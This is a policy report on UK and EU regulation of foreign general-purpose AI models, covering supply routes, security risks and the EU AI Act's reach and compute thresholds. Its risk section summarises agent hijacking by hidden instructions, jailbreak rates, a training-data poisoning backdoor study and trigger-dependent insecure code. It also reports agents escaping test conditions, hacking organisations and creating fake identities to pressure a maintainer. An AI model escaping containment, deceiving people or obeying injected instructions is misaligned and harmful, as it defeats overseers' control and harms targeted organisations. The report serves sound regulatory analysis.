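# Regulating general-purpose AI models in the UK and EU: security risks from foreign AI services

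## General-purpose AI models and the ways foreign ones reach users

A general-purpose AI model is software that can perform many different tasks, from drafting letters to writing computer code, and that other companies can build into their own products. The chatbots ChatGPT and DeepSeek run on such models. American and Chinese companies make most of the powerful ones, and people in the UK and the EU use them through apps, through cloud services or by downloading them. This makes it harder for UK and EU regulators to question or restrain the companies, which usually answer first to their home governments. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, places the makers of most of the advanced models "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". How much influence a regulator keeps depends heavily on how the model reaches the user.

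### Models, weights and systems

A model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a computer has the model predict the next word in a passage of text, measures the error and adjusts the numbers to make the next prediction slightly more accurate. Leading models train on tens of trillions of words and word fragments, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, and a training run can last more than 100 days.

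The French company Mistral trained its flagship model, Mistral Large 4, for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia processors in its own data centres (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). The model has one trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them in any single step of calculation.

Training produces a file of numbers, called weights. To answer a question, a computer uses the weights to calculate a response one word or part of a word at a time, without changing them. Anyone with the file and enough processors can do this without the company that trained the model. Some companies therefore guard the file and sell access to the model, while others publish it, making theirs an open-weight model. Even when the weights are published, outsiders seldom learn how the company made the model. Of 95 notable models from 2025, Stanford HAI counted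 only four with open-source training code.

An AI model becomes an AI system when a company adds components such as a screen interface, a login page or a connection to email. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on a GPT model. *Recital 97*, in the preamble to the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), distinguishes models from systems for the sake of "legal certainty". Content filters and access controls often belong to the system, so two products built on identical weights can behave quite differently, and testing one gives an inspector only part of what they need to know about the other. According to the European Commission, an AI agent, which carries out tasks such as booking travel or editing files, typically contains a general-purpose model and also counts as a system.

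### Four routes to a British or European user

A model's provider is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A foreign AI service is any model or AI product whose provider is based outside the UK or, for EU law, outside the EU. *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, reproduces the Commission's examples of how a model can enter the EU market, including through a software library, a public download site, a cloud service or a copy installed on a customer's own machines. For security, most cases fall into four arrangements, which differ in who controls the computer that runs the model.

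| Route | Where the model runs | Who can see the user's data | Who can change the model | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's own app or API | Data centres that the provider owns or rents | The provider | The provider | The provider |
| A cloud company that hosts the model | The cloud company's data centres, often in a region the customer picks | The cloud company in principle; the provider if the contract allows it | The provider and the cloud company; with open weights, often the customer as well | The cloud company; for a closed model, the provider too |
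| Weights that the user downloads | The user's own machines | The user | The user | The user |
| A product or agent with the model inside | Wherever the product's maker has arranged | The maker and whoever runs the model for it | The maker, who can also replace it with another model | The maker and any company it depends on |

People can use a foreign model through the provider's own app, which sends their text to the provider's computers and returns only the answer. An API, or programming interface, lets a company's software send requests to the model and receive results in the same way. Stanford HAI found that API access was the most common form of release in 2025, covering 45 of the 95 notable models. The customer never holds the model's weights, so the provider can switch to a different version overnight without changing the name. It can also close an account or withdraw from a country,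 by its own choice or on orders from its home state. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) reported that, after US restrictions in 2026, a second Commons committee warned that British scientists could lose important technologies "at a whim".

Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing power and also sell access to models that run on it. A customer in Munich can often insist that the computer be in Germany, but its owner may still be an American company subject to American law. The model provider's control over the service depends largely on whether the model's weights are open. The cloud company offers a closed model under an agreement with the provider, which can end the agreement or supply a new version. With an open-weight model, the cloud company may have downloaded the publicly available file. The provider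 then need not receive any of the customers' data and has no technical means of stopping the service.

Users can also run the weights locally, without involving any outside company. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are testing Chinese open-weight models this way on secure infrastructure, alongside American and European ones, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*. Ofonagoro (2026), in *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models*, points out that a local copy still needs testing, access controls and oversight. Keeping data on site does not fix a flaw in the weights, and badly configured software around the model can still send information out.

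A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter needs about a terabyte of memory to run locally, far more than an ordinary office computer has, so many organisations that want a large open-weight model will rent a cloud company's machines to run it. Smaller models run on modest equipment. Once others have copied a model of any size, the provider cannot recall or repair those copies. It can publish a corrected version, but each holder decides whether to install it. The Commons committee called open-weight models easy to adopt and difficult to control after release.

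The last route is the hardest to see from outside, because users deal with a familiar brand and may not know which model it uses. Ecosia, a German search engine, moved from the American developer OpenAI to the French developer Mistral in May 2026. By October it was replacing Mistral with a group of open-weight models that includes the Chinese-developed Qwen, GLM and Kimi, which it obtains through a German platform called Melious. According to TechNode's *Ecosia switches from Mistral to open-weight AI models* (2026), the chief executive's reasons were that costs had roughly halved and quality had improved.

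American firms have made similar changes. 王 (2026) reports in *Chinesische große Sprachmodelle erobern internationale Unternehmen* that Lindy, a start-up, moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude models to DeepSeek V4 in June. Chen (2026) reports in *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* that Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, built its first in-house model on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Both articles come from Chinese state outlets with an obvious interest in the story, but they rest on the companies' own announcements. A European customer of such a firm would be using a Chinese model through an American company's product.

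### Who is who in a mixed supply chain

Products often combine these routes. Suppose a software firm in Lyon sells water companies an assistant that reads maintenance reports and suggests repairs. The firm builds it on a Chinese developer's open-weight model, which it runs on an American cloud company's servers. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the AI Act's list of definitions, has terms for most of the parties involved.

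The Chinese developer is the provider of the general-purpose model. The Lyon firm is a downstream provider, a company that builds its own product on a model. It is also the provider of the finished assistant, which carries its name. Adapting the model with a few thousand maintenance reports would not normally make the firm the model's provider as well. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that happens only when the changes use more than a third of the original training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The water company is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work.

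The Act's definitions give no specific role to the cloud company when it only hosts the model, even though it physically controls the machines. The Act does define importers and distributors, but both definitions concern AI systems, and a model on its own is not a system. The company's position could change if it offered the model under its own brand or built it into its own assistant.

Elsewhere in the chain, too, a company's legal role does not always match its practical control. The Chinese provider carries whatever duties attach to the model, yet it cannot see the maintenance reports or disable the Lyon firm's copy. The American host could stop the service the same day. The water company, which has the most to lose, may know only the name of the Lyon firm, so an inspector might have to trace the model's origin through two contracts. If the software firm were in Leeds and sold only to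 British water companies, each company would do the same job, but UK law has no equivalent set of legal roles for them.

### Where the leading models come from

Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from the United States for 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea and one each from France and the UK. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. These figures are rough because they come from a hand-picked database, which assigns a model to a country if one author of the accompanying paper works at an institution there. The company tally also counts the work of DeepMind, the London laboratory, under its American parent, Google. Europe would remain far behind the United States and China even after a generous correction.

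As of late 2026, American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, still have the most capable models, which they mostly keep closed. Some estimates put the leading Chinese laboratories three to six months behind, according to the Green European Journal's *Beyond the Race*. The Chinese laboratories' open-weight models are among the most downloaded in the world.

Mistral is the main European developer. It published the weights of Large 4 in late October, and *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the company pitches it to businesses that worry about losing access to closed models. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) judged the preview version close to the big Chinese models but no rival to those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Mistral's own results for the improved release were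 similar. It roughly tied with the Chinese GLM-5.3 on an index of coding ability, but in blind comparisons of code, graders preferred the answers of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 78% of the time. The training was European, but the processors came from Nvidia, an American company, and Stanford HAI notes that a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

It is less clear how widely businesses use Chinese models. *IA : « Les modèles chinois s'affirment comme des alternatives »* (Ducellier, 2026) attributes more than half of the text that language models process worldwide to Chinese models, and says they have won over even French suppliers that advertise their national independence. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) found that open-weight models were still far from the norm in business use outside a few niches, though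 several executives said they were experimenting with them. These accounts can both be right, because the worldwide total includes China's own enormous use. Kulp's account is probably closer to the current situation in Britain and Europe, although Ecosia's switch suggests that this could change quickly.

### Two legal regimes

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models as well as particular uses of AI, which the European Commission's *AI Act* overview sorts by level of risk. Providers that put a general-purpose model on the EU market, including foreign ones, must document the model, inform downstream providers, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it to deal with the authorities. Models released under a genuinely free and open licence are exempt from some of these duties, unless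 they pose systemic risk. That category is for the most capable models, and the Act presumes that it includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Providers of these models must also test for dangerous capabilities, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Providers of general-purpose models can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises them, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

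The UK has no equivalent law. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but the government has not introduced them, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). By October 2026, the government had also not used its new powers under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make AI safety regulations. Ministers point to existing law on data protection, competition, equality and online safety, as in an answer to an MP in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Each regulator applies its own part of that law to AI. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body but not a regulator, tests advanced models before and after release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee AISI access to a model before release. Binding rules are coming first for essential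 services such as energy and water, through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which gained provisions on risky suppliers and on AI in 2026.

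## Identifying the security risks of a foreign AI service

Banning a Chinese company's chatbot app would keep users' messages off that company's servers. It would do nothing about a criminal who had already downloaded the company's model. Before choosing a rule, a regulator therefore has to decide which harm it wants to prevent, and work out who would cause it, what access to the model they would need and who could stop them. Foreign AI services pose five main security risks:

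- Attackers use a capable model to break into other people's computer systems.
- The model is insecure, or someone has tampered with it, and the organisation using it suffers.
- Confidential data reaches a foreign company and, through it, perhaps a foreign government.
- An AI agent goes beyond its instructions and damages systems, possibly in another country.
- The supply stops because the provider withdraws the service or its home state orders it to.

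One product can carry several of these risks. If the water company connects the Lyon firm's assistant to its email, a forged maintenance report could trick the assistant into sending passwords to a stranger, and the American cloud company that hosts the model might have to give genuine reports to US investigators. An attacker could also use the same Chinese model to break into the water company's network, even if the company had never bought an AI product.

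### Attackers with capable models

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a model operate hacking tools and carry out an attack step by step. Security teams originally used such programs to test their own organisations. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to these frameworks and to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". One framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it.

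The NCSC found that the weaknesses these attackers exploited were not new. The frameworks are fast, thorough and cheap to run, so within minutes they can find a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. They also generate a lot of network activity, which makes them easy to detect for now. The agency judged that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

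These observations come from real incidents, which makes them valuable in a way that laboratory tests are not. But Martin does not report how many attacks there were or how many involved each model, so it is unclear how much Chinese models contributed. Three weeks earlier, officials launching the NCSC's annual review had described a surge in newly discovered software flaws without a corresponding rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both accounts can be right if attackers are mostly using AI to exploit old weaknesses. So far, AI seems to have made familiar attacks easier to carry out more than it has made new ones possible.

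Laboratory tests give a better idea of what a particular model could do for an attacker. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which the model had to attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in software that Google's Chrome browser uses to run web pages. Kimi K3 did not exploit any of them fully enough to run code of its choice, but the strongest models did so for about 20.

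The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built path to the target. AISI and CAISI therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, once someone had given it a way in. They tested the American models with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models than the scores suggest.

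Restricting closed models might hold attackers back only until open-weight models catch up. In April, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro's general abilities about eight months behind those of the leading models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June, had hacking abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. If that pattern holds, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed American model will appear in a downloadable model within months.

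Refusals built into the models offer limited protection. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's refusals. The American models tested for comparison responded to 8%. GLM-5.2 did much better in a later CAISI test, refusing most of 30 malicious hacking requests even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.

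Yet GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved turning a known flaw into a working attack, probably because the tasks were not worded in an openly malicious way and security researchers do the same work legitimately. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent such work either. Anyone with a model's weights can also alter them to remove the refusals, so these tests measure only how easily someone can misuse a model through prompts.

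### Insecure models and hijacked agents

An insecure model endangers the organisation that uses it. Agents are especially exposed because they read emails, web pages and documents from strangers and may mistake text in them for instructions. An attacker can hide commands in this material for the agent to carry out, which CAISI calls agent hijacking.

In 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents running R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running the leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so the evaluation did not measure any extra protection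 in DeepSeek's own app.

The US government had an interest in that result. CAISI carried out the evaluation in response to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which tasks it with assessing the AI of American "adversaries". The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the findings as evidence that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The measurements may still be accurate, but a European regulator would want to repeat them before acting on them, which would be hard for the tests that CAISI keeps private.

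CAISI's later work suggests that the weakness is not limited to Chinese models. In its test of GLM-5.2, CAISI hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, choosing the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each model. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system that continually generated new attacks. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American models.

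Even this comparison favoured the American models, because CAISI tested closed models with their providers' usual filters and open-weight models without any. This reflects what customers get, since a firm that downloads a model has to supply its own filters. But it also means that part of the gap comes from missing filters, which the firm can add. The 12-fold figure describes one DeepSeek model from 2025, so it would be a poor basis for a rule about Chinese models in general.

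### Hidden flaws and tampering

Ordinary tests can miss a flaw that appears only in unusual circumstances. A backdoor is a deliberate flaw of this kind. The model behaves normally until a particular word or phrase, called the trigger, appears in its input. One way to plant a backdoor is to add "poisoned" documents to the training data, much of which developers collect from the public web.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) measured how many documents an attacker would need to poison a model. The team, which included researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random word fragments, and was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever a prompt contained the trigger.

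The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter models. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. If a fixed number of documents is enough, large models may be easier targets, because their developers collect text from more places.

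The experiment does not show that anyone could plant a dangerous backdoor in a finished product. The backdoor made models write gibberish, which is a nuisance, and the largest model in the study was far smaller than today's trillion-parameter models. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. More worryingly, when they poisoned the later training itself, they taught a version of Meta's Llama model to comply with harmful requests whenever the trigger appeared. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

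Poisoning of this kind threatens models from every country, since developers in California, Paris and Hangzhou all train on text from the web. A provider that wanted a backdoor in its own model could add poisoned examples directly during training, without hiding documents online. An inspector who did not know the trigger would probably miss the backdoor.

CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, found what may be an accidental trigger for insecure code in DeepSeek-R1. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), it gave the model 50 programming tasks, each with 121 variations of details that should not have mattered, such as who the customer was. It ran each combination five times, for 30,250 prompts in total. Without these details, the model wrote insecure code 19% of the time. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet,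 the figure rose to 27.2%. Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

Each version produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 insecure programs, compared with about 48 at the normal rate. With so many versions to compare, one or two gaps of that size could arise by chance, but chance would not easily explain why the worst results clustered around subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. Another language model did most of the grading, and it was 91% accurate on a sample of 85 answers that a person also graded. CrowdStrike sells security software, so it benefits when customers worry about such flaws. It also published results from two Western models for comparison without naming them.

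CrowdStrike thought DeepSeek was unlikely to have deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that the flaws might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Communist Party's values. CrowdStrike tested the raw weights, so moving the model to a server in Leeds would not remove the problem. It advised testing a model in the setting where it will be used. For the water company, that would mean testing with its own documents and instructions, because a general benchmark might never include the words that trigger insecure code.

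### Data and foreign governments

A provider's government may be able to demand whatever people type into the provider's own app or API. Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request that help. The 2021 Data Security Law adds a duty to cooperate when police or state security bodies collect data for national security or criminal investigations. These bodies need official approval, but neither law requires a warrant from an independent court.

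In early 2025, DeepSeek's privacy policy said it stored users' data on servers in China, where these powers apply. It is less clear how far they cover data that a Chinese company holds in Europe. China's government says it has never required companies to collect or store data illegally. Even so, DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, would be in a weak position to refuse a request from the security services.

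China also has rules specifically for generative AI services offered to its public. CrowdStrike notes that these services must follow "core socialist values" and that providers must explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. These rules may affect how a model answers a user in Britain, but they do not themselves allow officials to read that user's conversations.

American law also applies to data held abroad. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can require communications and cloud companies subject to American jurisdiction to produce data they control, wherever they store it. To obtain the content of messages, investigators generally need a warrant, for which they must show a judge probable cause that the search will produce evidence of a crime. For intelligence purposes, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008 and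 has renewed several times, allows the government to make companies help it monitor non-Americans outside the United States. A special court reviews the general procedures each year but does not approve individual targets.

The two countries differ most clearly in the limits they place on the state. American companies can challenge government orders in independent courts, and many publish figures on the requests they receive. The EU's Court of Justice nevertheless ruled in 2020 that American law did not protect Europeans' data adequately. In 2023 the Commission approved a new arrangement for transferring data, after the US government created a court to review complaints from abroad.

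British ministers may accept the risk of the US government accessing people's conversations with AI, but reject the same risk from China, because the United States is a close intelligence ally. This is a political judgement about the provider's home state, and testing the model cannot settle it. Each country's laws establish what its government could demand, but not how often it makes such demands.

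The CLOUD Act still applies to data that an American cloud company stores in a Munich data centre. Encryption protects stored files, but the computer running the model normally has to process text unencrypted. Running an open-weight model on site keeps that text away from both the model provider and the cloud company.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

An agent can also do damage when no attacker has hijacked it. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* (UKTN, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped their test conditions, went onto the internet and hacked several organisations.

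AISI reported that an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, then created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer noticed and refused. In a statement quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI said it had not previously seen deception this severe that was "targeted at a real person, unprompted, in the real world". Some commentators suspected OpenAI and Anthropic of publicising their incidents to show how powerful their models were. AISI has no model to sell, so its account is harder to dismiss on those grounds.

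The four companies are all American, so these incidents are not evidence of a specifically Chinese danger. They are also not evidence that Chinese agents behave better, since American companies may test more or disclose more. A regulator cannot use them to estimate how often agents fail in ordinary office work, where the tasks and permissions are different.

Incidents involving AI agents can cross borders before anyone notices. A British user might start an agent that runs on a server in Ireland, relies on an American model and damages a company in Germany. The German authorities would need records from several companies to establish whether the user, an attacker or a fault in the agent was responsible.

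### Which risks come from foreign origin

One way to separate the two kinds of risk is to imagine that Mistral had published the weights of Kimi K3 from Paris. Attackers would have the same tool, and an agent built on it would be just as easy to hijack and just as likely to exceed its instructions. These risks depend mainly on the model's abilities, its safeguards and what the user allows it to do. European authorities could more easily question the company, but they still could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

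The risks of data access and loss of supply depend much more on the provider's home state. If Mistral ran a service in its own French data centres, the provider would be outside the direct reach of Chinese or American officials. The service would also be less vulnerable to a foreign government's decision to cut off access, such as the US order of June 2026, although Mistral would still need American processors for future models.

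The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that dependence on Chinese models gives the Communist Party leverage and creates openings for Chinese intelligence, "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". The concern about leverage is reasonable for hosted services and for firms that rely on future releases, but weaker for a model a company has already downloaded, because the copy will keep working. A closed American model can therefore pose a greater risk to continuity of supply than a downloaded Chinese one.

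Deliberate tampering is the hardest risk to judge. A government could press a provider to plant a backdoor, and an inspector could not rule this out by testing the model. Neither the poisoning experiment nor CrowdStrike's study is evidence that any government has done this. A regulator therefore has to consider the home state's motives, its power over the provider, and the harm a compromised model could cause. It might reasonably accept a model with unexplained behaviour for drafting leaflets but reject the same model for controlling pumps.

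### Who could act

A regulator that cannot reach the provider of a foreign AI service may still be able to act through a cloud company, the maker of a product that includes the service, or the organisation using it, depending on the risk and how the service is supplied.

| Risk | Provider's own app or API | Model hosted by a cloud company | Downloaded weights | Product or agent with the model inside |
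|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers use the model | The provider can block requests and close accounts | The cloud company can check customers and cut them off | Nobody can withdraw the copy; likely victims can secure their systems | The maker can block users; so can whoever runs the model |
| The model is insecure or has a backdoor | The provider can repair it; the deployer can limit its access to other systems | The customer can test it; the cloud company can add filters or remove it | The user can test it, add filters or replace it | The maker can test or replace it; the deployer can limit its access |
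| Data reaches a foreign company or government | The user can withhold sensitive data; the provider can store less | The customer can choose another host; the cloud company can challenge orders | The user can keep data on site and secure the machines | The maker can choose the host; the deployer can withhold sensitive data |
| An agent exceeds its instructions | The provider can suspend access; the deployer can restrict permissions | The cloud company can stop the model; the deployer can restrict permissions | The user can restrict permissions or shut the agent down | The maker can disable the agent; the deployer can restrict permissions |
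| Supply stops | The provider or its home state can restore access; the user can arrange a substitute | The customer can move an open-weight model to another host, but needs a substitute for a closed one | The user can keep running the copy, but may get no updates | The maker can switch models; the deployer can keep a manual fallback |

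## Deciding whether the law reaches a foreign provider

Article 2 of the AI Act applies the law to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, including one in Hangzhou or San Francisco with no office in Europe. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the article's current wording. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, gave companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk systems. As Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes, it did not delay the duties for general-purpose models.

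The harder questions are which models count as general-purpose, who is responsible for them and which duties apply. The European Commission, through its AI Office, bases its enforcement on its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

### General-purpose models on the EU market

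The Act defines a general-purpose model by its abilities. But the Commission thought it impractical to list the tasks such a model must perform, so it looks first at training compute. It normally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 operations and the model can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. The number of parameters alone can be misleading, because compute also depends on how much data the developer uses. One of the Commission's examples has only 600 million parameters but passes the mark because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), while another with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens falls short.

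The compute figure is only a first check. A model that can only transcribe speech or play chess is outside the category however much compute went into it, while an unusually versatile small model can fall within it. The large language models that most concern security officials clearly qualify.

A provider places a model on the EU market when it first supplies the model there as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Any method of supply counts, including uploading the weights to a public site from which people in the EU can download them. In that case the developer is still the provider, not the site's owner. A Chinese company with no European staff or customers can therefore come under the Act by posting a model's weights online.

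The rules for AI systems reach further, because they can also cover a provider or deployer outside the EU if someone uses the system's output inside the EU. A consultancy in Leeds that runs a Chinese model on its own machines and sends the analysis to a client in Lyon could fall under those rules even if it never sells software in the EU.

The August 2027 deadline for models released before August 2025 may also cover later versions of those models. The Commission generally treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024 and was still releasing versions built on it after August 2025. Those later versions arguably share the extra time, although a company releasing a newly pre-trained model on the same day would have had to comply at once.

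### When a European firm becomes the provider

Suppose the Chinese developer in the Lyon example had released its model only outside the EU, and the Lyon firm had obtained it there and built it into the maintenance assistant. Under the guidelines, the model reaches the EU market when the assistant does, and the Chinese developer is still the model's provider. But if the developer has clearly and unequivocally ruled out distribution and use in the EU, including inside other companies' products, the Lyon firm becomes the provider of the model as well as of the assistant.

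Some developers exclude Europe from their licences. Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models, for example, cover the whole world except the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. The guidelines leave open whether such an exclusion is enough to put a provider outside the law's reach when people in the EU can still download the model.

This rule gives the AI Office a company it can reach, but that company may not know much about the model. The Lyon firm would have to publish a summary of training data it had never seen, and it would probably also be breaching the licence. A water company that built its own assistant on the same model for internal use could be in the same position. The rule is therefore more likely to discourage European firms from using such models than to produce useful information about them.

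A firm that modifies a model can also become its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The Commission chose that threshold to indicate a change that significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If the firm cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original training used, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other.

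Ordinary adaptation uses far less compute than the threshold. If the Lyon firm trained DeepSeek-V3 on 5,000 maintenance reports of 2,000 tokens each, it would use about 2 × 10^18 operations, and the threshold is roughly half a million times higher. The Commission accepts that few modifications may qualify at present and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

A firm that does cross the threshold only has to document its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the firm also takes on the safety and security duties for the modified version.

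This test is weak on security because someone can make dangerous changes to a model with a tiny fraction of the original compute, such as removing its refusals or training it on a few hundred poisoned examples. The Commission calls the one-third figure indicative, so it could still argue that a change that used less compute had significantly altered the systemic risk, but it would first have to notice the change and find the person who made it.

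### Systemic risk and the compute threshold

The Act reserves its safety and security duties for models with "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Training a model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations creates only a presumption that it has them. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Because companies plan in advance how much computing they will use, the notice may be due before training ends.

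The provider can argue that its model is less capable than the figure suggests, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot avoid the category by citing its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a dangerous model with good safeguards still has systemic risk, which the safeguards help manage.

An outsider can often estimate training compute from published facts. For many language models, the guidelines give this approximation:

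Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, a computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. It performs about four more to work out how the parameters should change. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

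That estimate is 33 times the threshold for a general-purpose model but only a third of the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. It includes only the parameters used at each step, because the Act counts operations and the computer skips most of the parameters. Using all 671 billion would give about 6 × 10^25, well above the systemic-risk threshold. The estimate leaves out later training, but DeepSeek would have had to triple the total to reach 10^25.

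The guidelines also let providers estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. If the 4,000 processors that Mistral used for Large 4 ran for two months at the speed and efficiency that the Commission assumes for Nvidia's H100 chip, the total would be about 1.0 × 10^25, roughly equal to the threshold. Newer chips would give a higher total. The guidelines allow an error of 30% in a provider's estimate, so a company this close to the threshold might in good faith place its model on either side.

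DeepSeek-V3 shows how efficient training can weaken a rule based on compute. Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* reports that EU policymakers were considering changing the compute threshold soon after DeepSeek became famous in January 2025. *DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that European officials worried the company's success would encourage others to rush out similar small models and cut corners on safety.

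Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger one, makes the problem worse. The guidelines count the compute used to produce those answers, unless the answers are publicly available, but not the compute used to train the larger model, even though the smaller one benefits from it. Two models with similar hacking abilities could therefore fall on opposite sides of the compute threshold.

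The threshold may also catch too many models. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months. It dates from 2023, when far fewer companies could afford that much computing power. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

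Raising the compute threshold would exempt models that are no longer among the most advanced, but it would also exempt more efficient ones like DeepSeek's. Lowering it would have the opposite effect. No single threshold avoids both problems, because the relation between compute and ability changes as training methods improve.

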